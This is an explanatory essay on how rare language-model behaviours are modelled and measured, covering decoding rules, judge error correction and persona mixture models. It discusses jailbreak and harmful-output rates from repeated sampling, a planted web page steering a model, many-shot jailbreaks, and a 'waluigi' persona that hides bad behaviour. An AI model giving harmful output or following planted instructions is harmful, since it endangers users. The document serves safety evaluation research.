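# Formal models of language model behaviour and the assumptions behind claims about rare outputs

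## What it means for a language model to have a distribution over behaviours

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its replies by drawing from those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a different reply each time, and users can see replies that no tester saw. How often a model will refuse a request, flatter a user or give dangerous instructions depends on the combined probability of a very large number of possible replies.

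### Tokens and whole outputs

Language models operate on tokens, which are chunks of text produced by a fixed splitting procedure. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) put one token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. They describe a large language model as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Developers fit this function in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they shift its probabilities towards replies that people or automatic graders rate as good and away from replies they consider harmful. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that undesirable outputs are often frequent after pre-training and become improbable only through post-training.

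To write a reply, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, runs the function again on the longer text, and continues until it draws a token that marks the end. Write x for the prompt, meaning everything that stands in front of the output: the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the standing instructions (the "system prompt") that the operator sends along with each query. Write y for the output, with tokens y₁ to yₘ. The probability of the whole output is then a product of conditional probabilities:

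P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The autoregressive factorisation writes the probability of an output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. It assumes nothing about the model, since the chain rule of probability allows any distribution over strings to be written in this form. A language model computes every factor, so a researcher with access to the next-token probabilities can calculate the probability of a given output exactly. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. If "I" has probability 0.6 as the first token, "cannot" 0.5 after it, "help" 0.8 after that, and the end marker 0.5 after "help", then the reply "I cannot help" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

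Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a reply gives the chance of getting that reply only if the software samples from those probabilities unchanged. Such sampling is one decoding rule, or procedure for turning the probabilities into text, and operators can choose others. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, one reply to the prompt has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. A probability for an output or a behaviour is therefore incomplete without the decoding rule.

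A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A sentence of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. A service that answered the same prompt a billion times a day would produce that exact sentence about once in three thousand years. Yet the sentence might be an ordinary refusal, of the kind the model gives to this prompt nearly every time.

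### A behaviour as a function on outputs

The two facts fit together because a behaviour is a property that many strings share. Formally, a behaviour is a function B that marks each output, with B(y) = 1 if the output shows the behaviour and B(y) = 0 if it does not. The probability of the behaviour on prompt x is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that B marks:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · B(y), summed over all outputs y

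Whether a behaviour is common or rare has little to do with the probability of any one text that expresses it. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options. There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible outputs, all equally improbable. If the first token determines whether the reply is a refusal, half of these outputs are refusals and p(x) is 0.5. If a behaviour appears only when the first 20 tokens match one particular sequence, its probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even though more than a billion different outputs show it.

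Nobody can carry out the sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10²³⁵ strings of length 50. Researchers instead sample outputs and estimate p(x) as the share that shows the behaviour. This works well for common behaviours. When the marked outputs have a small enough total probability, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, as Dorman and colleagues note, and it is then hard to tell whether the behaviour is rare or truly absent.

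Some behaviours come in degrees, and for these B gives a score instead of a yes or no. Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories, a small model trained on children's stories, and scored each completion with the automated readability index, a standard measure of how hard a text is to read. For rare outputs, the average score is usually less useful than the probability that the score falls in some range, for example that a children's story is very difficult to read. Setting a range turns the score back into a binary behaviour, and the range is part of that behaviour's definition.

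Computing B requires a judge, which can be a person but is more often another model acting as a classifier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity it estimates as the probability that the judge marks a sampled output as harmful. The paper's judge reads the query together with the output, because a sentence that is harmless in answer to one question can be harmful in answer to another. It gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and the paper counts an output as harmful if it scores 0.75 or above. A threshold of 0.5 would define a different behaviour, with a rate at least as high.

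### Two sources of chance

Up to this point the prompt has stayed fixed. In use it varies, and the output depends on two draws: a user sends some prompt, and the software then samples an output to it. The population from which the first draw comes is the prompt distribution, D. It could be all the messages that a chatbot receives in a week, or the questions in a benchmark, or the attempts of people who are trying to get round the model's refusals. The second draw has the probability p(x) of showing the behaviour, which is the elicitation probability of the prompt. Averaging over the first draw gives the behaviour rate:

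r = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x

A statement such as "the model does this once in ten thousand times" gives a rate, r, which has no definite meaning until the input distribution, D, is fixed. Suppose that one message in 10,000 to a chatbot asks for something dangerous, that the model complies with 1 per cent of such requests, and that it never produces dangerous material otherwise. The same model then produces dangerous material at a rate of one in a million over all messages and one in a hundred on a benchmark made up only of dangerous requests.

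Most safety evaluations collect many prompts, or search for unusually effective ones, but take only one or a few outputs for each. Angell and colleagues instead sampled many outputs for each of 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse. They used no jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training). For each of five safety-trained models, they compared a single greedy output per query with 10,000 outputs sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy output to 1.6 per cent of the queries, but at least one harmful output among the 10,000 samples to 74.0 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. The order of the models could also change. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B on greedy outputs, but reached 63.9 per cent after 10,000 samples, compared with Llama's 74.0 per cent.

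These figures need careful interpretation because the comparison changes the decoding rule as well as the number of outputs, and because one harmful output in 10,000 is compatible with a very small p(x). They also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, independently each time, it would flag at least one output for 63 per cent of the queries even if the model never produced anything harmful. The judge's error rate must have been lower than that for Olmo-3-7B, because a rate of only about two in 100,000 would already account for the whole 17.9 per cent. If the judge was no less accurate on the other models' outputs, most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is real. The lower the probability being measured, the more the result depends on this assumption about the judge.

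### How a behaviour can be rare

A behaviour rate can be low because few prompts elicit the behaviour, because few samples on any given prompt show it, or both. The table gives an example of each case, all with r equal to one in a million. The last two columns show the chance of seeing at least one failure (an output with the undesired behaviour) in two tests of a million outputs each. Both tests draw prompts independently from D.

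| What is rare | Prompts that can elicit it | p(x) on those prompts | A million prompts, one output each | A thousand prompts, a thousand outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| Samples | all | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 63% |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 47% |

If a test uses a fresh prompt for every output, each output fails with probability exactly r in all three cases, so the test measures the average failure rate but not how the failures are spread across prompts. Sampling repeatedly from fewer prompts does distinguish the cases, but it will rarely detect a failure confined to one prompt in a million, because a test of a thousand prompts will almost never include such a prompt.

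If a failure is rare because few prompts cause it, anyone who finds one of those prompts gets the failure every time and can share the prompt. If it is rare because each prompt produces it in only a small fraction of samples, there is no special prompt to share, but anyone who sends any request often enough will eventually get the failure.

### Why low rates matter at scale

If users send n independent queries from D, each with failure probability r, the expected number of failures is n · r, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a million, a million queries give one expected failure and a 63 per cent chance of at least one, and three million queries raise that chance to 95 per cent. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance for a million queries at this rate by n · r, which gives 1, but the approximation is good only when n · r is far below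 1.

Large services handle far more than that. Chatterji and colleagues counted a seven-day average of 2.627 billion messages a day to ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025. The number is probably higher now. In July 2025 about 700 million people used the service each week and sent 18 billion messages; by the autumn of 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. If each user still sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 4.4 billion a day. Established users may send more than this assumes, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up, but new users pull the average down.

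Even on the 2025 count, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million messages would occur about 2,600 times a day. Its rate would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the expected number of occurrences to be less than one a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries daily. A test of 5,000 independent prompts, with one output each, has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-million behaviour.

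This arithmetic requires r to refer to the same D as the queries, and the queries to be independent. The first condition rules out multiplying a rate from a benchmark of harmful requests by the total number of ChatGPT messages, because nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations concern practical guidance, information-seeking or writing, by Chatterji and colleagues' classification. Real users break the second condition when they copy prompts from one another or resend their own. If each query still follows D, this correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged, but it can greatly change the chance of at least one. In the table's case where one prompt in a million always fails, the million queries might consist of a thousand different prompts, each sent a thousand times. The expected number of failures would still be one, but 99.9 per cent of the time there would be none, and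 in nearly all other cases there would be a thousand.

### The questions people ask

Developers, regulators and critics use a model of this kind to answer several different questions, which they often phrase the same way ("will it do this?"). The answers depend on different assumptions.

- Can the behaviour occur at all? This turns on whether any output that shows it has a probability above zero, and so on the decoding rule. It does not require a prompt distribution.
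- How often does it occur? The answer is r, and an estimate from a test assumes that the test prompts come from the D in question and that the judge makes few errors compared with the rate itself.
- On which prompts does it occur? No test covers more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so an answer needs some assumption about how p(x) varies between them. One option is to extrapolate from the highest values of p(x) in a sample. Another is to treat the model as a mixture of latent components, unobserved distributions with different behaviours, whose weights shift with the prompt.
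- How much more often would it occur if the prompts changed? If p(x) stays the same for each prompt and only D moves, the new rate is a reweighted average of the old values. Prompts that the old D hardly ever produced have no old values to reweight, and for those the answer depends on an assumption about what they share with prompts that someone has tested.

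## Which outputs have non-zero probability, and which rare rates can be measured

A language model computes a non-zero probability for every possible output, so training never rules a behaviour out completely. Many arguments about rare behaviours start from this premise, but it is often false of the text a user can receive, because the software that generates the text discards many outputs.

### Why every token has a positive probability

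At each position in the text, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(z_w), summed over all tokens w

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a finite output is a product of token probabilities, so it is positive too. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) states this result for any prompt and any finite sequence. The support of the raw distribution (the set of outputs with non-zero probability) therefore contains every finite text that can be built from the vocabulary.

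This argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights and to one whose developers have spent months suppressing dangerous answers. It also sets no lower limit on the probability. A token whose score is 30 below the highest has a probability of at most e⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and an output that contains two such tokens has a probability below 10⁻²⁶.

### How decoding rules remove outputs

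Many decoding rules truncate the distribution. At each step, they set the probability of some tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes two of these rules, top-k and top-p, as widely used. The table applies several rules to a toy example in which a user asks how to pick a lock and the reply can open with "I" (probability 0.6), "Sorry" (0.37) or "First" (0.03).

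| Decoding rule | Tokens it keeps | Kept here | Probability of "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | all | all three | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.5 | all, after dividing the scores by 0.5 | all three | 0.002 |
| Greedy | the likeliest | "I" | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | the k likeliest | "I", "Sorry" | 0 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose total exceeds the threshold | "I", "Sorry" | 0 |
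| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | those with at least this fraction of the top token's probability | "I", "Sorry" | 0 |

Suppose that in the reply "First insert a wrench", the tokens after "First" and the end marker have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Under full sampling the reply has probability 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.003, so it appears about once in 330 samples. Under top-p, the software adds up the probabilities of the opening tokens, starting with the most likely, reaches 0.97 after "Sorry", and discards "First", which makes the reply impossible. The same rule keeps all the equally likely 50-token outputs in the earlier example, even though each is improbable, because truncation depends on the rank of each token at its own step and not on the probability of the whole output.

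Truncation can also make a behaviour more common. In the example, the probability of "I" rises from 0.6 to 0.62, and any harmful reply that opens with it becomes proportionally more likely. Removing one output also doesn't make a behaviour impossible, since the instructions might equally begin "I can show you". To show that p(x) is zero, a tester would have to show that every output with the behaviour contains a token that truncation removes. This is easy only under greedy decoding, where each prompt has a single output to read. In Angell and colleagues' comparison of greedy decoding with full sampling, Phi-4 gave a harmful greedy output to about 3 of the 313 queries and at least one harmful sample to about 85. If the judge was right, at least 82 queries had a p(x) of zero under greedy decoding and above zero under full sampling.

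Operators can also remove outputs by forcing them into a fixed format, giving zero probability to any token that would break it. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", no output can contain lock-picking instructions, but a format with one free-text field excludes very little. Limited numerical precision can also round a token's probability to zero. In the usual 32-bit format, this happens when the token's score is about 104 or more below the highest; in 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. This limit applies only to single tokens, because the software does not need to store the probability of a whole output to generate it. Outputs with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can therefore remain in the support.

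Whether an output has non-zero probability depends on the decoding rule, and knowing that the probability is non-zero does not reveal how large it is.

### Outputs that never end

Every distribution over finite texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, but some sets of next-token probabilities do not define such a distribution, because they leave some probability that generation never stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model tight if generation ends with probability one. If a model is not tight, its probability of producing a finite output with a given behaviour and its probability of producing one without it add up to less than one.

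A model can give the end token a positive probability at every step and still not be tight. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 27 per cent at the second and 12 per cent at the third. It then falls so fast that finite texts have a total probability of only 0.702, and generation continues for ever in the other 30 per cent of cases. If the chance of stopping falls more slowly, as 1/(t + 1) at step t, generation ends with probability one. Tightness depends on whether the stopping chances, each conditional on not having stopped earlier, add up to infinity.

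Du and colleagues prove that every Transformer (the architecture behind most current chatbots) with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that it stops generating with probability 1. Its internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text grows, so the probability of the end token never falls below some constant c > 0. The chance of producing n tokens without stopping is then at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. But c may be tiny. If c = 10⁻⁹, the average length could be as high as a billion tokens.

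The theorem covers only full sampling. Welleck and colleagues construct a model that always ends under full sampling but ranks the end token last at every step. Any truncation rule that discards even one token discards the end token, so generation never stops. Their experiments with trained recurrent networks, an older architecture, suggest that truncation can cause this in practice too. For top-k and top-p, they propose keeping the end token among the tokens that can be sampled at every step.

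Most services stop generating after a maximum number of tokens. Every output then ends, whether or not the model is tight, but the support changes. Fragments replace the longer outputs, and each fragment has the combined probability of all the outputs that begin with it. This can lower a behaviour rate, for example when the limit cuts off a dangerous recipe in the last 100 tokens of a reply. It can also raise one, for example when a story quotes abuse and the limit cuts off the condemnation that follows. Researchers should therefore state the length limit when they report a rate.

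### The raw model and the deployed system

The operator of a hosted chatbot adds a system prompt to the model and decoding rule, and may also filter users' messages and the model's replies or connect tools such as web search. Users receive outputs from the distribution of this whole system, so a given output can be more or less probable than it would be from the raw model.

Suppose the raw model gives a harmful reply to some prompt with probability 10⁻³, and an output filter replaces 99 per cent of such replies with a fixed refusal. Users then see a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁵. If the filter is the only addition, the system's probability of a harmful reply cannot exceed the raw model's. A system prompt or a tool removes that guarantee, because it changes the text on which the model conditions. For example, a web search can return a page containing instructions that a stranger planted,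 and the model may then behave in a way that it almost never would have in response to the user's message alone. Some behaviours, such as deleting a file, are possible only if the system has a tool for them.

A claim that "the model" can do something usually concerns the raw distribution. The theorem in a later section that requires a positive prior weight for an undesired component also concerns the raw distribution. Angell and colleagues measured raw models too, by running open-weight models directly. The raw distribution is relevant for these models because anyone who downloads the weights can choose the decoding rule and leave out the filters. Counts of incidents at a hosted service describe the system, and they can change when the operator edits the system prompt, even if the weights stay the same.

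### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The size of a rate can only be found by measurement, and the judge that counts harmful outputs makes mistakes. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags (the false-positive rate). Suppose the true rate r is 10⁻⁵, s = 0.9 and f = 10⁻³. Of a million outputs, about 10 are harmful and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and the flag rate is about 100 times the true rate. If f were zero, the flag rate would be only 10 per cent too low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) states more generally that the relative error for rare content is roughly f/r, so false positives matter far more than misses.

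The correction follows from writing the flag rate q as the sum of correct and false flags:

q = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and recent work on judges has revived it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it requires s to exceed f. The estimate becomes unstable when the two are close. In the example, the estimator gives (0.00100899 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 10⁻⁵.

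In practice a tester has only estimates of q, f and s. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the resulting variance. For failure rates it reads

Var(r) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of outputs that the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people have labelled to estimate f and s.

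For common behaviours the correction works well. With r = 20 per cent, s = 0.9, f = 0.05, 500 labelled outputs of each kind and a very large n, the standard error is about one percentage point. For the rate of 10⁻⁵, a million judged outputs give a standard error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.5 times the rate, even if the tester knows f exactly. If f is estimated from 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error is 35 times the rate, and more judged outputs would barely reduce it because the second term does not contain n. To reduce the standard error to half the rate, a tester who knew f would need about 50 million judged outputs. Without knowing f, the tester would also need people to label roughly 50 million harmless outputs or more.

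Such noise can be falsely reassuring. When the flag rate falls below f, the formula gives a negative rate, and some researchers then report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of peer review. In the example, with f known exactly, the formula would give a negative rate in about 39 per cent of tests of a million outputs. The formula also can't give a useful estimate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of failure patterns and flagged none of the outputs in one batch, where the true failure rate could have been almost anything.

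Having people review the flagged outputs takes less work. Checking all 1,009 flags would identify the 9 real failures and give a lower bound on the number of failures in the sample, without an estimate of f. But the reviewers must be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed one false flag in twenty, they would add 50 spurious failures to the 9 real ones.

### Measured error rates of safety judges

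Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compared safety judges with people found false-positive rates far above the 0.1 per cent in the example. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge on 855 pairs of replies from AI agents, one written with a memory of earlier interactions and one without. *SARSteer* (2025) checked 500 replies from models that take audio input. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts label 270 replies. It reports error rates of 3.7 and 9.6 per cent as shares of all 270 replies, so the table instead uses approximate rates within each class, calculated from the paper's precision figure.

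| Study | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 76 (13%) | 26 of about 194 (13%) |

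These samples contain many harmful and borderline replies, so f may be much lower on ordinary traffic. Audits of this size could not confirm that, because a judge with f = 0.1 per cent would flag none of 772 harmless outputs 46 per cent of the time. The correction also assumes that f is the same in the labelled sample and in the test. The first two rows undermine that assumption, because the same judge's false-positive rate was 3.6 times as high when the replies drew on memory.

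A judge can agree closely with people overall and still flag many harmless replies. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for unsafe replies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge in *SARSteer* reached 0.81 but flagged more than one in eight harmless replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used, at effectively the same threshold. The researchers attacked four models with harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark. People then labelled 6,642 outputs that the judge had flagged, and rated only 1,437 (22 per cent) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but its counts are clear.) Four other judges scored close to chance on a balanced subset. This was a hard test, because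 the subset contained only outputs that had already triggered one judge and left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

Most flags can be wrong even when f is very small. If s is 0.9, the true rate is six in a million and f is about two in 100,000, the ceiling implied by the Olmo-3-7B results, 78 per cent of flags would be wrong. The 22 per cent figure cannot be assumed to apply to Angell and colleagues' queries, which used no attacks, but it shows why a single flag in 10,000 samples is weak evidence. If each flag had an independent 22 per cent chance of being correct, a query with one flag would probably have no harmful output, while a query with 20 flags would have a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. But false flags on the same query may well share a cause, such as a topic that the judge misclassifies, and 20 flags would then be only slightly stronger evidence than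 one.

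## Splitting the distribution into latent behaviours

Even a perfect judge would only give rates for the prompts in the test. To reason about other prompts, many researchers assume that the model's distribution is a weighted sum of simpler distributions, each with its own behaviour, and that the prompt changes the weights. Write s for a whole text, prompt and output together. The mixture model is then

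P(s) = w₁ · P₁(s) + w₂ · P₂(s) + … + wₖ · Pₖ(s)

where the weights are positive and sum to one. Each Pᵢ is a latent component, "latent" because nobody can see which component a text came from. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to picking component i with probability wᵢ and then drawing the entire text from it.

For questions about one undesired behaviour, theorists usually group the components into two:

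P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ is the undesired component and α is its prior weight, before any prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) bases a theorem about jailbreaks on this form.

Any distribution is a mixture of two copies of itself, so the mixture formula alone places no constraint on the model. It becomes a claim about the model only when someone specifies the components.

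### Sources, authors and characters

The simplest way to split the distribution is by the source of the training text. If developers train a model on an encyclopaedia, a medical forum and an abusive message board, the training data is a mixture of three distributions. Wolf and colleagues point out that each may behave differently. The network has this structure only to the extent that it fits the data.

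Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats the components as authors. His toy example is an encyclopaedia in which a single author writes each article. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions (A), a third believe another (B), and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author of new articles with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network wrote A text 89 per cent of the time. Andreas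 built the components into the data for this experiment, and he concedes that models trained on real text infer their authors less cleanly, since these models sometimes contradict themselves within a single document.

Other writers split the distribution into characters rather than authors. "Simulator theory" treats a language model as a simulator of all the processes that could have generated its text. Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* describes the output as a weighted "superposition" of the processes consistent with the prompt. On this account, describing a character called Jane as having an IQ of 9,000 should make her answers worse, because such descriptions are more common in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes.

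*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots after post-training. Its authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. In the paper's formal statement, pre-training produces a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about "the Assistant", the character whose side of the conversation the model writes. Post-training raises the weight of the hypotheses that predict the desired replies and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation narrows further. A long prompt full of examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests would then work as a jailbreak because it is overwhelming evidence for a compliant Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent persona, that the model always stays in character, or that personas explain all of its behaviour.

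### When a mixture is guaranteed

De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its elements does not change its probability. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example, because heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. The mixture works as if someone had first picked a bias at random and then tossed a coin with that bias for ever. The tosses can still be correlated, as *Deep de Finetti* (2023) notes, because early heads are evidence that the coin favours heads and so make later heads more likely.

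The sequence must be infinite, or part of one that could continue forever. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But a red first ball rules out a red second ball, which can't happen in any mixture of independent draws.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) applies the theorem to a model that predicts exchangeable data perfectly. It shows that the internal summary the model uses to make predictions must contain everything the text so far reveals about the hidden distribution. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) adds that generating a long continuation with such a model is equivalent to sampling the hidden parameter.

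Ordinary text is not exchangeable. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different probabilities, and most reorderings of a sentence are gibberish. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) therefore applies de Finetti's theorem to a Transformer only if the distribution of its output sequences is exchangeable. A prompt made of unrelated worked examples nearly meets this condition, as do Andreas's articles, which list propositions in random order, but a conversation does not. Modelling a chatbot as a mixture is therefore an assumption, and the theorem does not supply the mixture's components or their weights.

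### Whole texts and next tokens

A mixture over whole texts differs from a mixture over next tokens. Suppose one author in ten is rude, half of a rude author's sentences are insults, and polite authors never insult anyone. For simplicity, treat each sentence as a single token. In a mixture over whole texts, one author writes the entire text, whereas in a mixture over next tokens with fixed weights, an author is drawn again at random for each sentence.

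| Probability of an insult | Mixture over whole texts | Mixture over next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In the first sentence | 5% | 5% |
| In the second, after an insult | 50% | 5% |
| In the second, after a polite sentence | 2.6% | 5% |
| Anywhere in 100 sentences | 10% | 99.4% |

The two mixtures give the same probabilities for the first sentence, so they can only be distinguished by testing what follows a prompt. Suppose the prompt is an insult. Only a rude author could have written it, so in the whole-text mixture the next sentence is an insult with probability one half. In the next-token mixture, the first sentence has no effect on the second. A whole-text mixture can be rewritten as a next-token mixture, but only with weights that change after every token.

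Part of Nardo's essay depends on this distinction. It conjectures that a chatbot will eventually collapse into a "waluigi", a character with the opposite of the desired traits. Nardo argues that one rude line rules out the polite character, but polite lines never rule out a rude character who is pretending. This conclusion does not follow in the whole-text mixture, because 90 per cent of conversations have a polite author and stay polite for ever. It does follow if the weights are fixed at every step, or if the model loses access to earlier text. A model that could use only the last ten sentences would have at least about a 1 in 18,000 chance of producing an insult in each sentence, however long it had been polite, so every conversation would eventually contain one.

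Nardo also describes the model's scores before the softmax as an interpolation between the characters' scores. Averaging scores gives a third kind of distribution, because it multiplies powers of the probabilities instead of adding the probabilities. A polite character with a large weight could then make an insult almost impossible, however strongly the rude character favoured it.

### One model, many splits

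Even for a mixture over whole texts, the components are not unique. The table shows two ways to split the distribution of a model with four possible outputs. Each row divides an output's probability between a bad component and a good one, and each component's total is its prior weight.

| Output | Model | Split 1, bad | Split 1, good | Split 2, bad | Split 2, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
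| Polite refusal | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Insult | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Prior weight | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the first split, the bad component always misbehaves. In the second, it has twice the prior weight but gives a helpful answer half the time, as a character hiding something might. No prompt could show which split is right, because both add up to the same P, which determines how the model responds to any prompt.

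If the bad component misbehaves with probability b₋ and the good one with probability b₊, the only constraint on the prior weight from the model's overall rate is

0.10 = α · b₋ + (1 − α) · b₊

Any α between 0 and 1 satisfies this for some choice of b₋ and b₊. Wolf and colleagues narrow the choice by scoring behaviour from −1 to +1 and requiring the bad component to have a negative average score. If all scores are either −1 or +1, the bad component must misbehave more than half the time, so α must be below 0.2 in the example. But α can still be arbitrarily small. A bad component that always gives dangerous instructions could have a weight of 0.001, with the good component supplying the rest of the dangerous instructions. A result that depends on α therefore needs a further reason to prefer one split.

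Several restrictions would provide one.

- The bad component produces only bad outputs and the good component produces none. Then α equals the unprompted behaviour rate, 0.10 in the example, but this merely gives the rate another name.
- The data are exchangeable and each component consists of independent draws. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* notes that the mixture is then unique, although someone must still decide which components count as bad.
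- Someone specifies both components in advance, for example by taking them from two known sources of text. If the two differ, at most one value of α fits. Specifying only the bad component isn't enough. With the bad component from the second split, any weight up to 0.2 leaves a valid good component.
- Researchers identify the components with something that they can measure inside the network.

### Persona directions in activations

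Evidence for the last option began with simple traits. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

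Later work looked for directions in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for character traits, which Anthropic calls *persona vectors*, for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and training data can shift a model along these directions, and adding one to the activations causes the corresponding behaviour. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, near helpful professionals. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made models stop identifying as AI assistants. The same axis exists in the models before post-training, which suggests that post-training selected a region that was already there.

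Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect a direction of this kind to the weights of a mixture with two components, a target persona and everything else. For each of five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from the persona, and also steered it by adding multiples of a vector to its activations. They computed the vector as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. They modelled steering as a change in the persona's prior weight and fitted this mixture model to the measured probabilities. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measurements.

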